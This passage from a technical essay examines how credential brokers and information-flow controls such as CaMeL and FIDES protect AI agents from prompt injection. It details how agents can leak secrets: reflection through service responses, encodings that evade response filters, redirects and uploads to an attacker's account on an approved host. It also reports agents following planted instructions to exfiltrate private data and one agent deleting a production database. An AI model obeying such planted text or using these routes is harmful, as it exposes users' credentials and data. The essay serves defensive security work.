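When the argument holds, an attacker can't replay the credential after the session. Cline suffered this kind of replay in February 2026. It began replacing its credentials on 9 February, the day adnanthekhan published the flaw, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to adnanthekhan, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Cline checked and replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a second program on users' machines. According to The Hacker News (2026), the unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. If the attacker had taken only a handle bound to the nightly job, the handle would have been useless once the job ended. Cline has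 since changed its publishing process to support OpenID Connect, which lets a job prove its identity to npm without a stored token.

A sealed handle makes revocation simpler because the operator can cut off the agent without replacing the token. Other programs that use the same token keep running, whereas replacing a readable token means updating all of them. Before leaving the token in place, though, the operator has to check a log of what passed through the broker to confirm that no response returned the secret and that the agent didn't create any new credentials.

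Operators still have to rotate credentials, replacing them at intervals or after a suspected leak, but with a vault they have fewer copies to find. Secrets that leak into code tend to stay there. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, whose scanners found about 23.8 million secrets in changes that developers published on GitHub in 2024. They also cite earlier academic work that found many such secrets still worked long afterwards. If the support agent pastes its placeholder into a script and publishes it, the company has to correct the script but doesn't have to replace the token.

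## How a secret can leak back through the broker

A broker adds the secret to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, but the service's response returns to the sandbox. If the response contains the secret, the agent can read it without escaping the sandbox. Destination binding doesn't prevent this, because the request goes to an approved host.

### Reflection

Reflection is the return of a substituted secret to the agent inside a service's response. OpenAI's documentation for `domain_secrets`, its placeholder setting, includes a request that would cause reflection if nothing prevented it. The sample prompt asks the model to send the placeholder in the Authorization header to `httpbin.org/headers`, the test address that returns a request's headers, and to report what it sees. The response would look roughly like this:

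```
{
  "headers": {
    "Authorization": "Bearer debug-secret-123",
    "Host": "httpbin.org"
  }
}
```

OpenAI states that raw secrets don't appear in the model's context. In this example, that can be true only if the proxy removes the secret from the response, a step the documentation doesn't mention. The sample secret is a dummy, and few operators would approve httpbin.org for a real key. But an operator can send the same request with a dummy secret to test whether a broker removes secrets from its responses.

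Few services have a page that repeats headers, but many repeat other parts of a request. In *Deno Sandbox*, a February 2026 Hacker News discussion of Deno's new product, one participant asked whether creating a customer with the placeholder as a name would produce a customer whose name was the real key. Another pointed to error messages such as "no such user: foo", and to any service that lets a caller set a property and read it back later.

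An agent can recover a secret in two requests by storing it in a service and reading it back. In the first request, the agent writes the placeholder into a field, the broker replaces it with the real secret, and the service stores the result. Perhaps days later, the agent reads the field with a second request that looks like any other read. If the field is public, as a GitHub comment is, an attacker can use their own machine to read the secret instead.

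A participant also raised the case in which the approved host is a model provider. Suppose the harness runs inside the sandbox and holds a placeholder for the provider's key. If the agent prints its environment variables, which could happen without an attacker, the harness sends the placeholder to the provider in the body of its next request. A broker that also substitutes in bodies would replace the placeholder with the real key, and the model would receive its own provider's key as part of the text.

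Ordinary debugging can also bring a reflected secret into the model's context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* analysed 17,022 skills and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found to debug logging, which exposes credentials because agent frameworks feed a program's printed output to the model. A script that prints a service's full response would expose a reflected token in the same way.

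### Substituting only in named headers

Thomas Ptacek of Fly.io, which makes Tokenizer, wrote in the *Deno Sandbox* discussion that the risk depends on where in the request the broker allows substitution. He called this "the big bug class" to watch for in such designs. Luca Casonato of Deno said in the same discussion that Deno's proxy replaces placeholders only in headers. It therefore won't insert a secret into the customer name or the conversation sent to the model provider, because both are in the request body.

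Novita, another sandbox provider, also substitutes secrets only in header values, not in bodies, paths, query parameters or WebSocket messages. However, its documentation doesn't limit a secret to one header. A hijacked agent could presumably put the placeholder in the User-Agent header, which identifies the client's software and which some services display in a list of recent logins.

A stricter broker limits where the agent can put the placeholder. dvergr's *Boundary secret injection* documents a sandbox for agents written in Clojure, in which the operator lists the permitted positions and header names for each secret. Request bodies are off limits by default. If the agent puts the placeholder anywhere else, the broker rejects the whole request.

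The operator still has to choose the positions carefully. dvergr's sample settings for the Brave search engine permit the key both in a header called `X-Subscription-Token` and in the query string, the part of a web address that contains the search terms. Search services often repeat the search terms in their results, so an agent that searched for its own placeholder could get the key back unless the broker removed it from the response. For services that require the key in the web address, such as FRED in the Corvic experiments, the broker should permit it only in the parameter for the key.

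If the proxy adds the whole header itself, as on Cloudflare, the agent has no placeholder to move to another part of the request. One participant in the Hacker News discussion thought this was safer and simpler. The secret can still leak through a page like `httpbin.org/headers`, which includes the headers it receives in its response.

### Cleaning the response

The broker can also search each response for the secret and replace it with the placeholder. Novita's documentation from August 2026 says its proxy "attempts" to do this for responses that match a secret and use a supported format. dvergr's broker searches both the body and the headers, and its developers call a single search at the broker "complete" because the agent never holds the real value. Every response does pass through the broker, but the secret may appear there in a different form, which the search could miss.

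The table shows OpenAI's dummy secret in several forms that a service might return.

| What the service does | What the response contains | Would a search for the exact secret find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | `debug-secret-123` | Yes |
| Encodes it in base64 | `ZGVidWctc2VjcmV0LTEyMw==` | No |
| Joins it to the username "bot" and encodes both | `Ym90OmRlYnVnLXNlY3JldC0xMjM=` | No |
| Changes it to capitals | `DEBUG-SECRET-123` | No |
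| Returns it in two fields | `debug-se` and `cret-123` | No |

A broker that also searched for the base64 form in the second row would still miss the form in the third. Base64 encodes three characters at a time, so adding a username changes how the password's characters are grouped and encoded. dvergr's developers avoid the related problem of encoded placeholders in outgoing requests by storing the username and password as one encoded secret. The broker can then find that encoded text in a response, but if the service decodes it and puts the plain password in an error message, the broker will miss the password.

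Browser Use's filter checks for several encodings, but no list can cover them all. To get past the filter, an attacker has to find a feature of an approved service that changes the secret reversibly. Many services may not have one, but a model provider does, because a language model can rewrite text however the caller asks, such as by putting a space between each pair of letters. Cleaning the response is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the secret out of the request body.

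A careless search can miss even an exact copy of the secret if the service compresses its response. Clients can often request a file in parts, and a proxy that checks each part separately can miss a secret split between two of them. Removing the secret from responses also doesn't help if the service has already published the secret. This is still worth doing as a second layer, because it catches a plain copy in an unexpected error message.

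### Building the request in the broker

Jin and colleagues report that CapSeal's broker constructs requests instead of forwarding them and also removes credentials from responses. For the support agent, such a broker could take an issue number and the comment text and write the rest of the request, so the agent would have no placeholder to put in the comment.

The broker can build the response in the same way. After posting a comment, the agent needs little more than confirmation and the comment's number. If the broker returns only those fields, a secret elsewhere in the response doesn't reach the agent, whatever its encoding. This works less well when the agent reads an issue, because it needs the full text, which could contain anything, including a secret. The broker can still drop the response headers and replace the service's error messages with its own.

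### Redirects and untrustworthy hosts

A service can respond with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. If the broker passes the redirect to the agent's code, the code sends a new request and the broker checks the new destination. If the broker follows the redirect itself without repeating its checks, it may send the real secret to a host that the operator never approved. HTTP libraries commonly drop the Authorization header when a redirect leads to another host, but they may keep a custom header such as `X-Subscription-Token`.

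An attacker can exploit automatic redirects without controlling the approved host, if the host has a page that redirects visitors to any address given in a link. dvergr's developers have left the problem for later, but list two possible solutions: turning off automatic redirects for requests that carry secrets, or checking the destination again at each redirect.

Redirects can also reflect a key back to the agent. If the key is in the web address, a service that corrects a small mistake in the address may send back the corrected address, including the key. That address is in a response header, so a broker that removes secrets only from response bodies would miss it.

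An attacker who controls an approved host doesn't need reflection, because the broker sends them the secret directly. This could happen if the operator approves every subdomain of a hosting company, since anyone can rent one and run a program there that records incoming headers. OpenAI also advises caution with intermediaries that pass requests on to other services. Attackers can also break into a well-chosen host, a case that Kenney and colleagues left out of their tests of Corvic's vault. A broker must send a bearer token to the service that needs it, but a signing broker limits the damage because a compromised host receives only a signature for one request.

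### Newly issued credentials

Sometimes a permitted request returns a credential that the broker has never seen. A login call returns a session token, and many websites set a cookie that keeps the client logged in. Renewing access through OAuth returns a new access token and sometimes a new token for the next renewal. File-storage services can issue signed links that let anyone who has them download the file. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing cookies and signed links from logs for the same reason as authorization headers.

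A search for known secrets won't find any of these new credentials. A new credential may be as useful to a thief as the sealed one, and it may still work after the handle is revoked, like a deploy key that a hijacked agent has registered. Here the attacker doesn't have to supply a key, because the service generates the credential and sends it to the sandbox.

CapSeal's stated goal covers this case. Jin and colleagues require that the agent never obtain the secret or a functional equivalent, such as a replayable session token. However, their leakage tests covered only the stored secrets, so they don't show whether CapSeal would catch a new token. The paper also doesn't explain how the broker would recognise one.

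If the agent doesn't need the new credential, the operator can prevent its creation, as with the deploy key. If the agent does need it, the broker can seal it before returning the response, as Tokenizer does with GitHub's one-hour tokens. The broker must be able to identify the field that contains the credential. If the service later adds a second credential in another field, it will reach the agent unsealed unless the broker returns only fields on an allowlist. For services whose responses the broker can't interpret, the operator can obtain the session token outside the sandbox and store it in the vault, as Anthropic advises.

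### The wrap-and-decrypt flaw in PKCS#11

Designers of cryptographic hardware have dealt with similar leaks for decades. Banks and governments keep important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that use the keys internally. Programs control many of these machines through PKCS#11, a standard interface first published in 1995. A program refers to each key by a handle, which normally reveals nothing about the key's value, and the machine acts as the broker.

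Each key has attributes that determine what the machine will do with it. The standard specified that keys marked "sensitive" could not leave the machine in plaintext, but they could leave in encrypted form because customers need backups and copies on other machines. Encrypting one key with another for this purpose is called wrapping.

Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed how to break the promise with two permitted operations. Suppose an attacker has handles for a sensitive key k₁ and for a second key k₂, whose attributes permit both wrapping keys and decrypting data:

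```
Wrap(handle of k₁, handle of k₂)  →  c = k₁ encrypted with k₂
Decrypt(c, handle of k₂)          →  k₁ in plaintext
```

Wrapping is safe on its own, because c is unreadable without k₂. Decrypting ordinary data is also a normal service. But the machine cannot distinguish c, which contains a key, from ordinary data, so it decrypts c and returns the key in plaintext.

This attack works only on keys that the machine may export in encrypted form. Clulow found other attacks that don't require export. PKCS#11 let programs derive new keys by combining an existing key with data of their choice. From one key for DES, an old cipher, an attacker could make 2¹⁶ related keys and search for all of them at once, which reduced the average search to 2³⁹ attempts. Clulow cites a machine costing about $1,000 that could make that many attempts in 22 hours.

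Forbidding the combination of wrapping and decryption might seem to solve the first problem. Delaune, Kremer and Steel (2008), in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, tested this and other restrictions with a mathematical model. The model keeps track of what the attacker knows and which attributes each handle has. Every operation is a rule. For wrapping, the rule is roughly:

```
If the attacker has handles for k₁ and k₂,
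   k₁ is exportable, and k₂ may wrap keys,
then the attacker learns k₁ encrypted with k₂.
```

A program called a model checker then searches every state the attacker can reach by applying the rules in any order, and reports any in which the attacker knows a sensitive key. Delaune and colleagues limited the number of keys and handles to make the search finite. They ran ten experiments, usually adding a restriction after the search found an attack. The table covers the first seven.

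| Change | What the search found |
|---|---|
| None beyond the standard's own rules | Clulow's attack |
| No handle may permit both wrapping and decryption | The attacker encrypts a key they know, imports it, and wraps the sensitive key with it |
| No handle may permit both encryption and importing wrapped keys | The attacker makes a second handle for the same key, then wraps with one handle and decrypts with the other |
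| No handle may permit both wrapping and importing wrapped keys | No attack |
| The machine also holds public-key pairs | The attacker uses a public key to import a key they know |
| Only a trusted key may wrap the sensitive key | The attacker extracts the trusted key, then uses it to get the sensitive key |
| Only a trusted key may wrap a trusted key | No attack |

In the eighth experiment, Delaune and colleagues extended the last rule to a public-key pair and again found no attack. In the final two, they modelled a weak way of encrypting long keys, and attacks reappeared. They warn that a configuration secure in their model may still have weaknesses in the details of its ciphers.

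Partial fixes also failed in software. Researchers at Ca' Foscari University tested three patches against three such attacks. Each patch blocked only one attack, so a secure configuration needed all three patches. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) describes a tool that generates such attacks automatically. In one test, the tool found an attack that did not use the existing key k₂ and instead had the device create a new key for both wrapping and decryption.

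*A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) reports that version 3.0 of the standard still permitted the known attacks. The protection based on trusted keys was optional, and the documentation didn't explain what could happen without it. The paper proposes separating the users' roles. Applications could keep the full interface, but only a key manager could create the trusted wrapping keys, and only a security officer could mark them as trusted. Focardi and Luccio proved in a model of the interface's core that an attacker who took over an application could not extract the sensitive keys.

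An agent's operator could make the same mistake as the designers of PKCS#11. Suppose the support agent may use a cloud service to decrypt customers' attachments, and the company has encrypted the passwords in a configuration file with the same key. If the agent can read the file, it can have the service decrypt the passwords. Each permission seems reasonable alone, as do permissions to write a field and later read it. The operator should use separate keys for attachments and passwords, and check what the agent could learn by combining its permitted requests. This check is practical for an agent with two or three permitted actions, but much harder for one with access to everything GitHub offers, because GitHub has far more operations than this model of PKCS#11 and can add new ones at any time.

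### Refusals that reveal information

A broker can also leak information through the way it refuses requests. If it returns "no such secret" for one request and "wrong host for this secret" for another, a hijacked agent can work out which credentials the company has and where they are valid. This is a much smaller leak than the token itself, but an attacker can use it to decide what to try next.

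*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, September 2026) proposes a credential wallet, a separate program that holds a user's keys and signed credentials. An agent booking a flight can ask the wallet to prove something about the user, such as membership of an airline's scheme. The wallet checks its policy and creates the proof without giving the agent the underlying credential. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend that the wallet use the same message for every denial so that it doesn't become an oracle, a system that reveals a secret indirectly through its answers. They also recommend that the wallet send the proof straight to the airline and tell the agent only whether it passed.

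Even a pass-or-fail answer can reveal a lot if the agent can ask repeatedly. Suppose a wallet confirms whether the user's budget covers a given price. An agent that halves the range with each question could find any whole-dollar budget up to $5,000 in at most 13 questions, because 13 answers can distinguish 2¹³, or 8,192, values. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest limiting the rate of requests or asking the user to approve each proof. They did not test their design, so it is unclear how often users would have to approve requests or whether users would read them.

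Response cleaning can itself let an agent check guesses about the secret. If the broker replaces every copy of the secret with the placeholder, an agent can send a guess to a service that repeats it and see whether the guess comes back changed. This is useless against a random 40-character token, but it would find a four-digit PIN in at most 10,000 attempts. Blocking the response without giving a reason prevents this only if other failures look the same, which is another reason to make refusals identical.

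Identical refusals make mistakes harder to fix. If the operator entered the wrong host name, neither the agent nor its user can tell why the request failed, and the agent may waste time on other approaches. The broker can log the reason where only the operator can read it. The broker in dvergr keeps such a log, which records the placeholder's name, its position in the request and the reason for the refusal, but never the secret.

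## Misuse of access without theft of the secret

An agent can do harm with a secret that the broker never reveals, because the broker carries out any request within the handle's limits. BoxLite, a sandbox whose proxy replaces placeholders with real keys, warns users that the placeholder is "not an authorization boundary", because code in the sandbox can use the credential's permissions at every allowed host.

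The broker is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the company's authority over the GitHub account, and a request to post a comment looks the same whether a maintainer or a planted issue prompted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can have a valid token without having authority for a specific request. Judging the request requires information about who delegated authority to the agent and where the content that prompted the action came from. A broker that identifies its caller has some information about the delegation but usually none about the content.

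Without stealing the secret, an attacker can use the agent to destroy something, move private data through a service the agent is allowed to use, or send data to the attacker's own account on an approved host.

### Destructive actions

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes an email containing instructions for an assistant to delete all of its owner's messages. When the owner asks for a summary of recent email, the assistant follows the instructions and sends the mail service a valid deletion request. Destination binding doesn't help, because the request goes to the right host and no data leaves.

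The support agent could do something similar with its permission to write to issues, such as closing every open bug report. This kind of damage can also happen without an attacker. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database with a token it had found in a file, but a sealed handle for the same token would have allowed the same deletion.

The operator can often prevent this harm by withholding permission to delete, since few tasks require an agent to delete things. It is harder to prevent when deletion is part of the job. For example, an agent that removes spam comments needs permission to delete comments, and a planted instruction could make it delete the wrong ones. Capping the number of deletions per run would limit the damage.

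### Private data in a public pull request

In May 2025, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by the security company Invariant Labs, showed how private data could leave GitHub while the token stayed where it was. The researchers connected GitHub's official MCP server to an account with one public repository and several private ones. They placed a malicious issue in the public repository, as any stranger could. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues.

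The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request named the private projects and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Each step was an ordinary tool call that the token permitted. Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch, because the problem lay in how the agent combined the tools.

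This was a single demonstration on accounts the researchers had prepared, using a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. It shows that the route exists but does not measure how often a current model would take it.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) started scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as tokens. This would catch an agent that pasted a credential into a pull request, but not one that pasted someone's salary or travel plans, because those don't look like credentials.

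Data can also leave after the agent has finished. Willison (2026) describes a Microsoft agent that could send messages containing images from external websites. When the user opened such a message, their software requested the image from the external site, and that request could carry private data. A broker that checks the agent's own requests would detect only a permitted message. Microsoft's file service, OneDrive, can also create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who received one could download the file.

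### An approved host and the attacker's account

An attacker can also supply their own credential. *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in October 2025, reports such a case. Anthropic had recently allowed network requests from the sandbox where Claude runs code. By default, the code could reach only a short list of hosts, mostly for installing software, but the list included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads from anyone with an API key.

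In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to analyse a document that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude saved the user's most recent conversation to a file and used the attacker's key to upload it to the attacker's account. The network rule allowed the upload, as designed, because the request went to an approved host. Sealing the user's credentials would not have stopped the attack, because it used none of them.

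Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and said a process error had caused the closure. The route still worked in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent that works on files on a user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same kind of upload with a confidential loan document. Cowork never prompted for human approval.

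Anthropic has since closed this route in Cowork. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that lets a request through to Anthropic's API only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so the proxy rejects requests with an attacker's key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Its engineers now regard an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, since approving a host gives the agent every function the host offers.

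Brokers differ in how they would handle such a request. A proxy that replaces only its own placeholders would forward the attacker's key unchanged. A proxy that overwrites the authorization header, as Docker's does, would replace the attacker's key with the user's, and the file would go harmlessly to the user's own account. This fails if the service also accepts a credential elsewhere in the request. CapSeal avoids the problem by rejecting any authorization header the agent supplies.

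OpenAI advises developers to approve only domains that attackers can't use to receive data. Few useful services meet this standard, because most let anyone open an account. GitHub is one of these, and the sample allowlist in OpenAI's instructions includes `github.com`.

### What an OAuth scope leaves out

When a user connects an account through OAuth, they approve scopes, which are named permissions such as "read email" or "send email". A sealed handle for the resulting token inherits these scopes. Google's scope for sending email lets an application send any message to any address from the user's account. The scope doesn't restrict a message's recipient, content or purpose, which distinguish a useful email from a leak.

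A service could offer a narrower scope that names the permitted recipients, but the user approves scopes when connecting the account, usually before they know who the agent will need to write to. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request permission for something more specific, such as one payment of a given amount to a given payee. The service has to support the extension, and the application has to request new approval for each task.

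Content is harder to restrict because the mail service has no information about which sentences are confidential or who shouldn't see them. A paragraph about next quarter's prices is fine to send to the sales team but harmful to send to a competitor.

The request doesn't include its purpose. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send a contract to a supplier. The next day, a planted email asks the assistant to send the same contract to the same supplier, before the company has agreed to its terms. The agent's two requests to the mail service could be identical byte for byte, so no check there could distinguish them. They differ only in what led the agent to make them, which the harness has a record of and the mail service doesn't.

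### Narrower permissions and rules outside the model

The simplest defense is to give the agent less access. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. Anthropic similarly says that an agent with read-only access to a database is safe to deploy far more widely than one that can write to it. Kenney and colleagues' threat scores also support limiting access, because an over-privileged connector remained the largest risk after they added a vault.

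Narrow permissions suit an agent with one job, such as the support agent, better than a general assistant, whose user may ask about a private repository in the morning and a public one in the afternoon. Invariant Labs therefore proposes a different rule: the agent may use any repository, but once it has used one, a program outside the model refuses calls to any other for the rest of the session. Under this rule, an agent that had read the planted issue in the public repository could not then open the private ones.

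This rule also blocks legitimate tasks that need two repositories. The sample version covers only GitHub's repository tools, so it wouldn't stop an agent from reading a private repository and emailing the code to someone. Like a quota, the rule needs a broker that keeps a record of earlier calls.

Rules in ordinary code can also contain mistakes. To prevent leaks through web addresses, Anthropic lets Claude's page-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Ayush Paul found a flaw in this design in July. In the file-upload case, Anthropic's own proxy also failed, but the virtual machine around it did not. An engineer who finds such a flaw can fix it for every later request, however, whereas training a model to resist an attack only makes the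 attack less likely to succeed.

Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and 5–6% of attacks succeeded within 100 adaptive attempts. A 5% chance is still high for an agent that reads text posted by strangers.

There is little direct evidence on how well brokers' rules prevent misuse. Jin and colleagues found no misuse with or without CapSeal, so their comparison can't show whether CapSeal prevents it.

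### Human approval

The harness could also ask a person to approve each consequential action. A person may know the purpose of a request, which a scope can't encode. When Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, he called approval the best defence then available, but predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

Anthropic's experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, largely supports this. Users approved about 93% of its permission prompts, which doesn't by itself show carelessness because most of the requests were probably legitimate. Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, although they also interrupted the agent more often. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the desktop application prompted users to confirm each tool call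 by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow".

One remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in which the agent can work without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. It has also given many of the remaining decisions to a second model, which wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic therefore treats this model as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

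Approval is most useful when people can judge what they are approving. Most people can decide whether to send a file to an address they have never written to, but not whether to run a long shell command. Anthropic decided against relying on prompts to approve shell commands in Cowork because its typical user can't read them.

### Hiding untrusted text behind a name

A sealed handle hides a secret from a model that might give it away. The same technique can hide text from a model that might obey it. In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them under variable names. To summarise an email, the system works like this:

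1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, to be stored as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it. It tells the privileged model only that `$VAR1` is ready.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the full text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller displays the summary.

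The controller replaces `$VAR1` with its value where the privileged model can't see it, much as a broker does with a placeholder. If the email contains a planted instruction, the quarantined model may follow it and write a false summary, but it can't delete or send anything. Willison allows one exception to the separation, which is that the controller can pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model after checking that it is on a fixed list of categories.

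The dual-LLM pattern treats everything the user types as trusted, including text copied from elsewhere. Anthropic tested this weakness in an internal exercise in February 2026, though not with a dual-LLM system. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine set-up steps and an instruction to read a file of AWS credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The agent followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. The pattern's variable names wouldn't have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user. If the credentials had been sealed, the file would have contained no usable secrets.

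### CaMeL and FIDES

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the steps correctly without reading the notes. When the quarantined model looks for Bob's address, an instruction planted in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

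Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how DeepMind's CaMeL system deals with this. The privileged model writes its whole plan in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, records which values were derived from which others, and tags each value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", although they are labels on data, not references that give access. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as an ordinary Python function. An email policy might allow a message only if the recipient's address came from a trusted source, and otherwise require the user's approval.

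Microsoft's system, FIDES, also tracks where data came from, but the model can plan one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted. The other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it:

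```
readers of x:               {Ana, Ben, Cleo}
readers of y:               {Ben, Cleo, Dev}
readers of x and y joined:  {Ben, Cleo}
```

FIDES hides a tool's result behind a variable only if reading the result would make the model's context less trusted or more confidential. Its rules can set different requirements for different parts of a tool call. For example, when an agent sends a message, it must choose the recipient in a trusted context, but the text may depend on an untrusted web page. Such rules can match the user's intent much more closely than an OAuth scope does.

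When a task requires the planning model to learn something from untrusted text, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls one bit, which isn't enough to carry an instruction. The operator can let the agent act on such an answer while blocking it from acting on free text.

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL tracks every way information can travel. FIDES follows data that the agent copies, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that a program in CaMeL can reveal one bit through a branch it doesn't take, because the interpreter marks nothing in that case. A program that repeats the test in a loop could presumably reveal more bits.

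### One task with both kinds of handle

Suppose the company's maintainers ask an agent to read issue 412, work out which part of the product is crashing, and email the private design notes for that part to the engineer responsible. The planning model could write this program:

```
issue  = read_issue(412)
part   = ask_quarantined("Which part crashes?", issue,
                         options=["login", "search", "billing"])
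notes  = read_private_notes(part)
owner  = look_up_owner(part)
send_email(to=owner, body=notes)
```

Sealed handles protect the GitHub and email tokens, and variable names keep the issue's text from the planning model:

1. The planning model writes the program from the maintainers' request alone, before anything has fetched the issue.
2. The interpreter calls the GitHub tool with a sealed handle. The broker adds the real token, and GitHub returns the issue. The interpreter stores the text as `issue` and labels it untrusted.
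3. The quarantined model reads the text, including any hidden comment. It can return only one of the three options.
4. The interpreter fetches the notes through the broker and labels them as readable by staff only. It gets the engineer's address from the company directory.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks that the address came from a trusted source and that its owner may read the notes. The broker then adds the email token.

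A hidden comment can still affect which of the three parts the quarantined model chooses. In the worst case, an engineer receives notes about the wrong part of the product. The address and the notes both depend on an untrusted answer, so the operator's policy has to make an exception for choices from a short list. If the program had asked the quarantined model to find the engineer's address in the issue, an attacker could have supplied their own address, but the check in the fifth step would have refused to send the email.

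Sealed handles alone would keep both tokens secret, but the hidden comment could still persuade an ordinary agent to email the notes to the attacker. Using only variable names instead would prevent the comment from changing the plan, but the tokens could still leak through ordinary debugging.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated workplaces. They planted instructions in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its rules allowed 21, because the model could still open a variable and read the contents. When the rules were enforced, no attack succeeded against either agent.

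This result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose, and one wrongly trusted field could let an attack through.

The rules also stopped both agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking.

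| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where the rules hardly restricted the ordinary agent and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because several tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent.

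In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) later tested whether these protections hold when several agents work together. They built a system in October in which a coordinating agent delegates to specialists, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. In one test, the coordinator retrieved job applicants' details from a database that also contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's planning model never saw the text, but its program pasted a summary into the request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

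Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model in each set-up. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the two channels. Most of the successes without CaMeL came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its results can't show a benefit. The tests used no policies on data, so they measured whether an attacker could change the plan, not whether private data could leave through a legitimate step.

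CaMeL still made the agents less capable. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The tasks were harder partly because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to document the format of every tool's results.

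AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, so a defence may block them without being robust. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the attacks after seeing which ones succeeded. In their June tests of ten defences, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack does little against CaMeL because its interpreter checks where a value came from, not how it is phrased.

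Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request relies more on data to specify the task. They compared requests that specify everything, requests that name the action but take details from a file, and open-ended requests such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of the open-ended tasks on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 43% to 64% of the more precise ones. Systems that restrict what the agent may do kept attack success low even on the open-ended tasks, but often did so by giving the agent read-only access. If a to-do list is meant to determine what the agent does, hiding the list from the planning model also hides the task. The support agent is easier to protect because its operator can name the actions in advance and let only the label and the wording of the reply depend on the issue.

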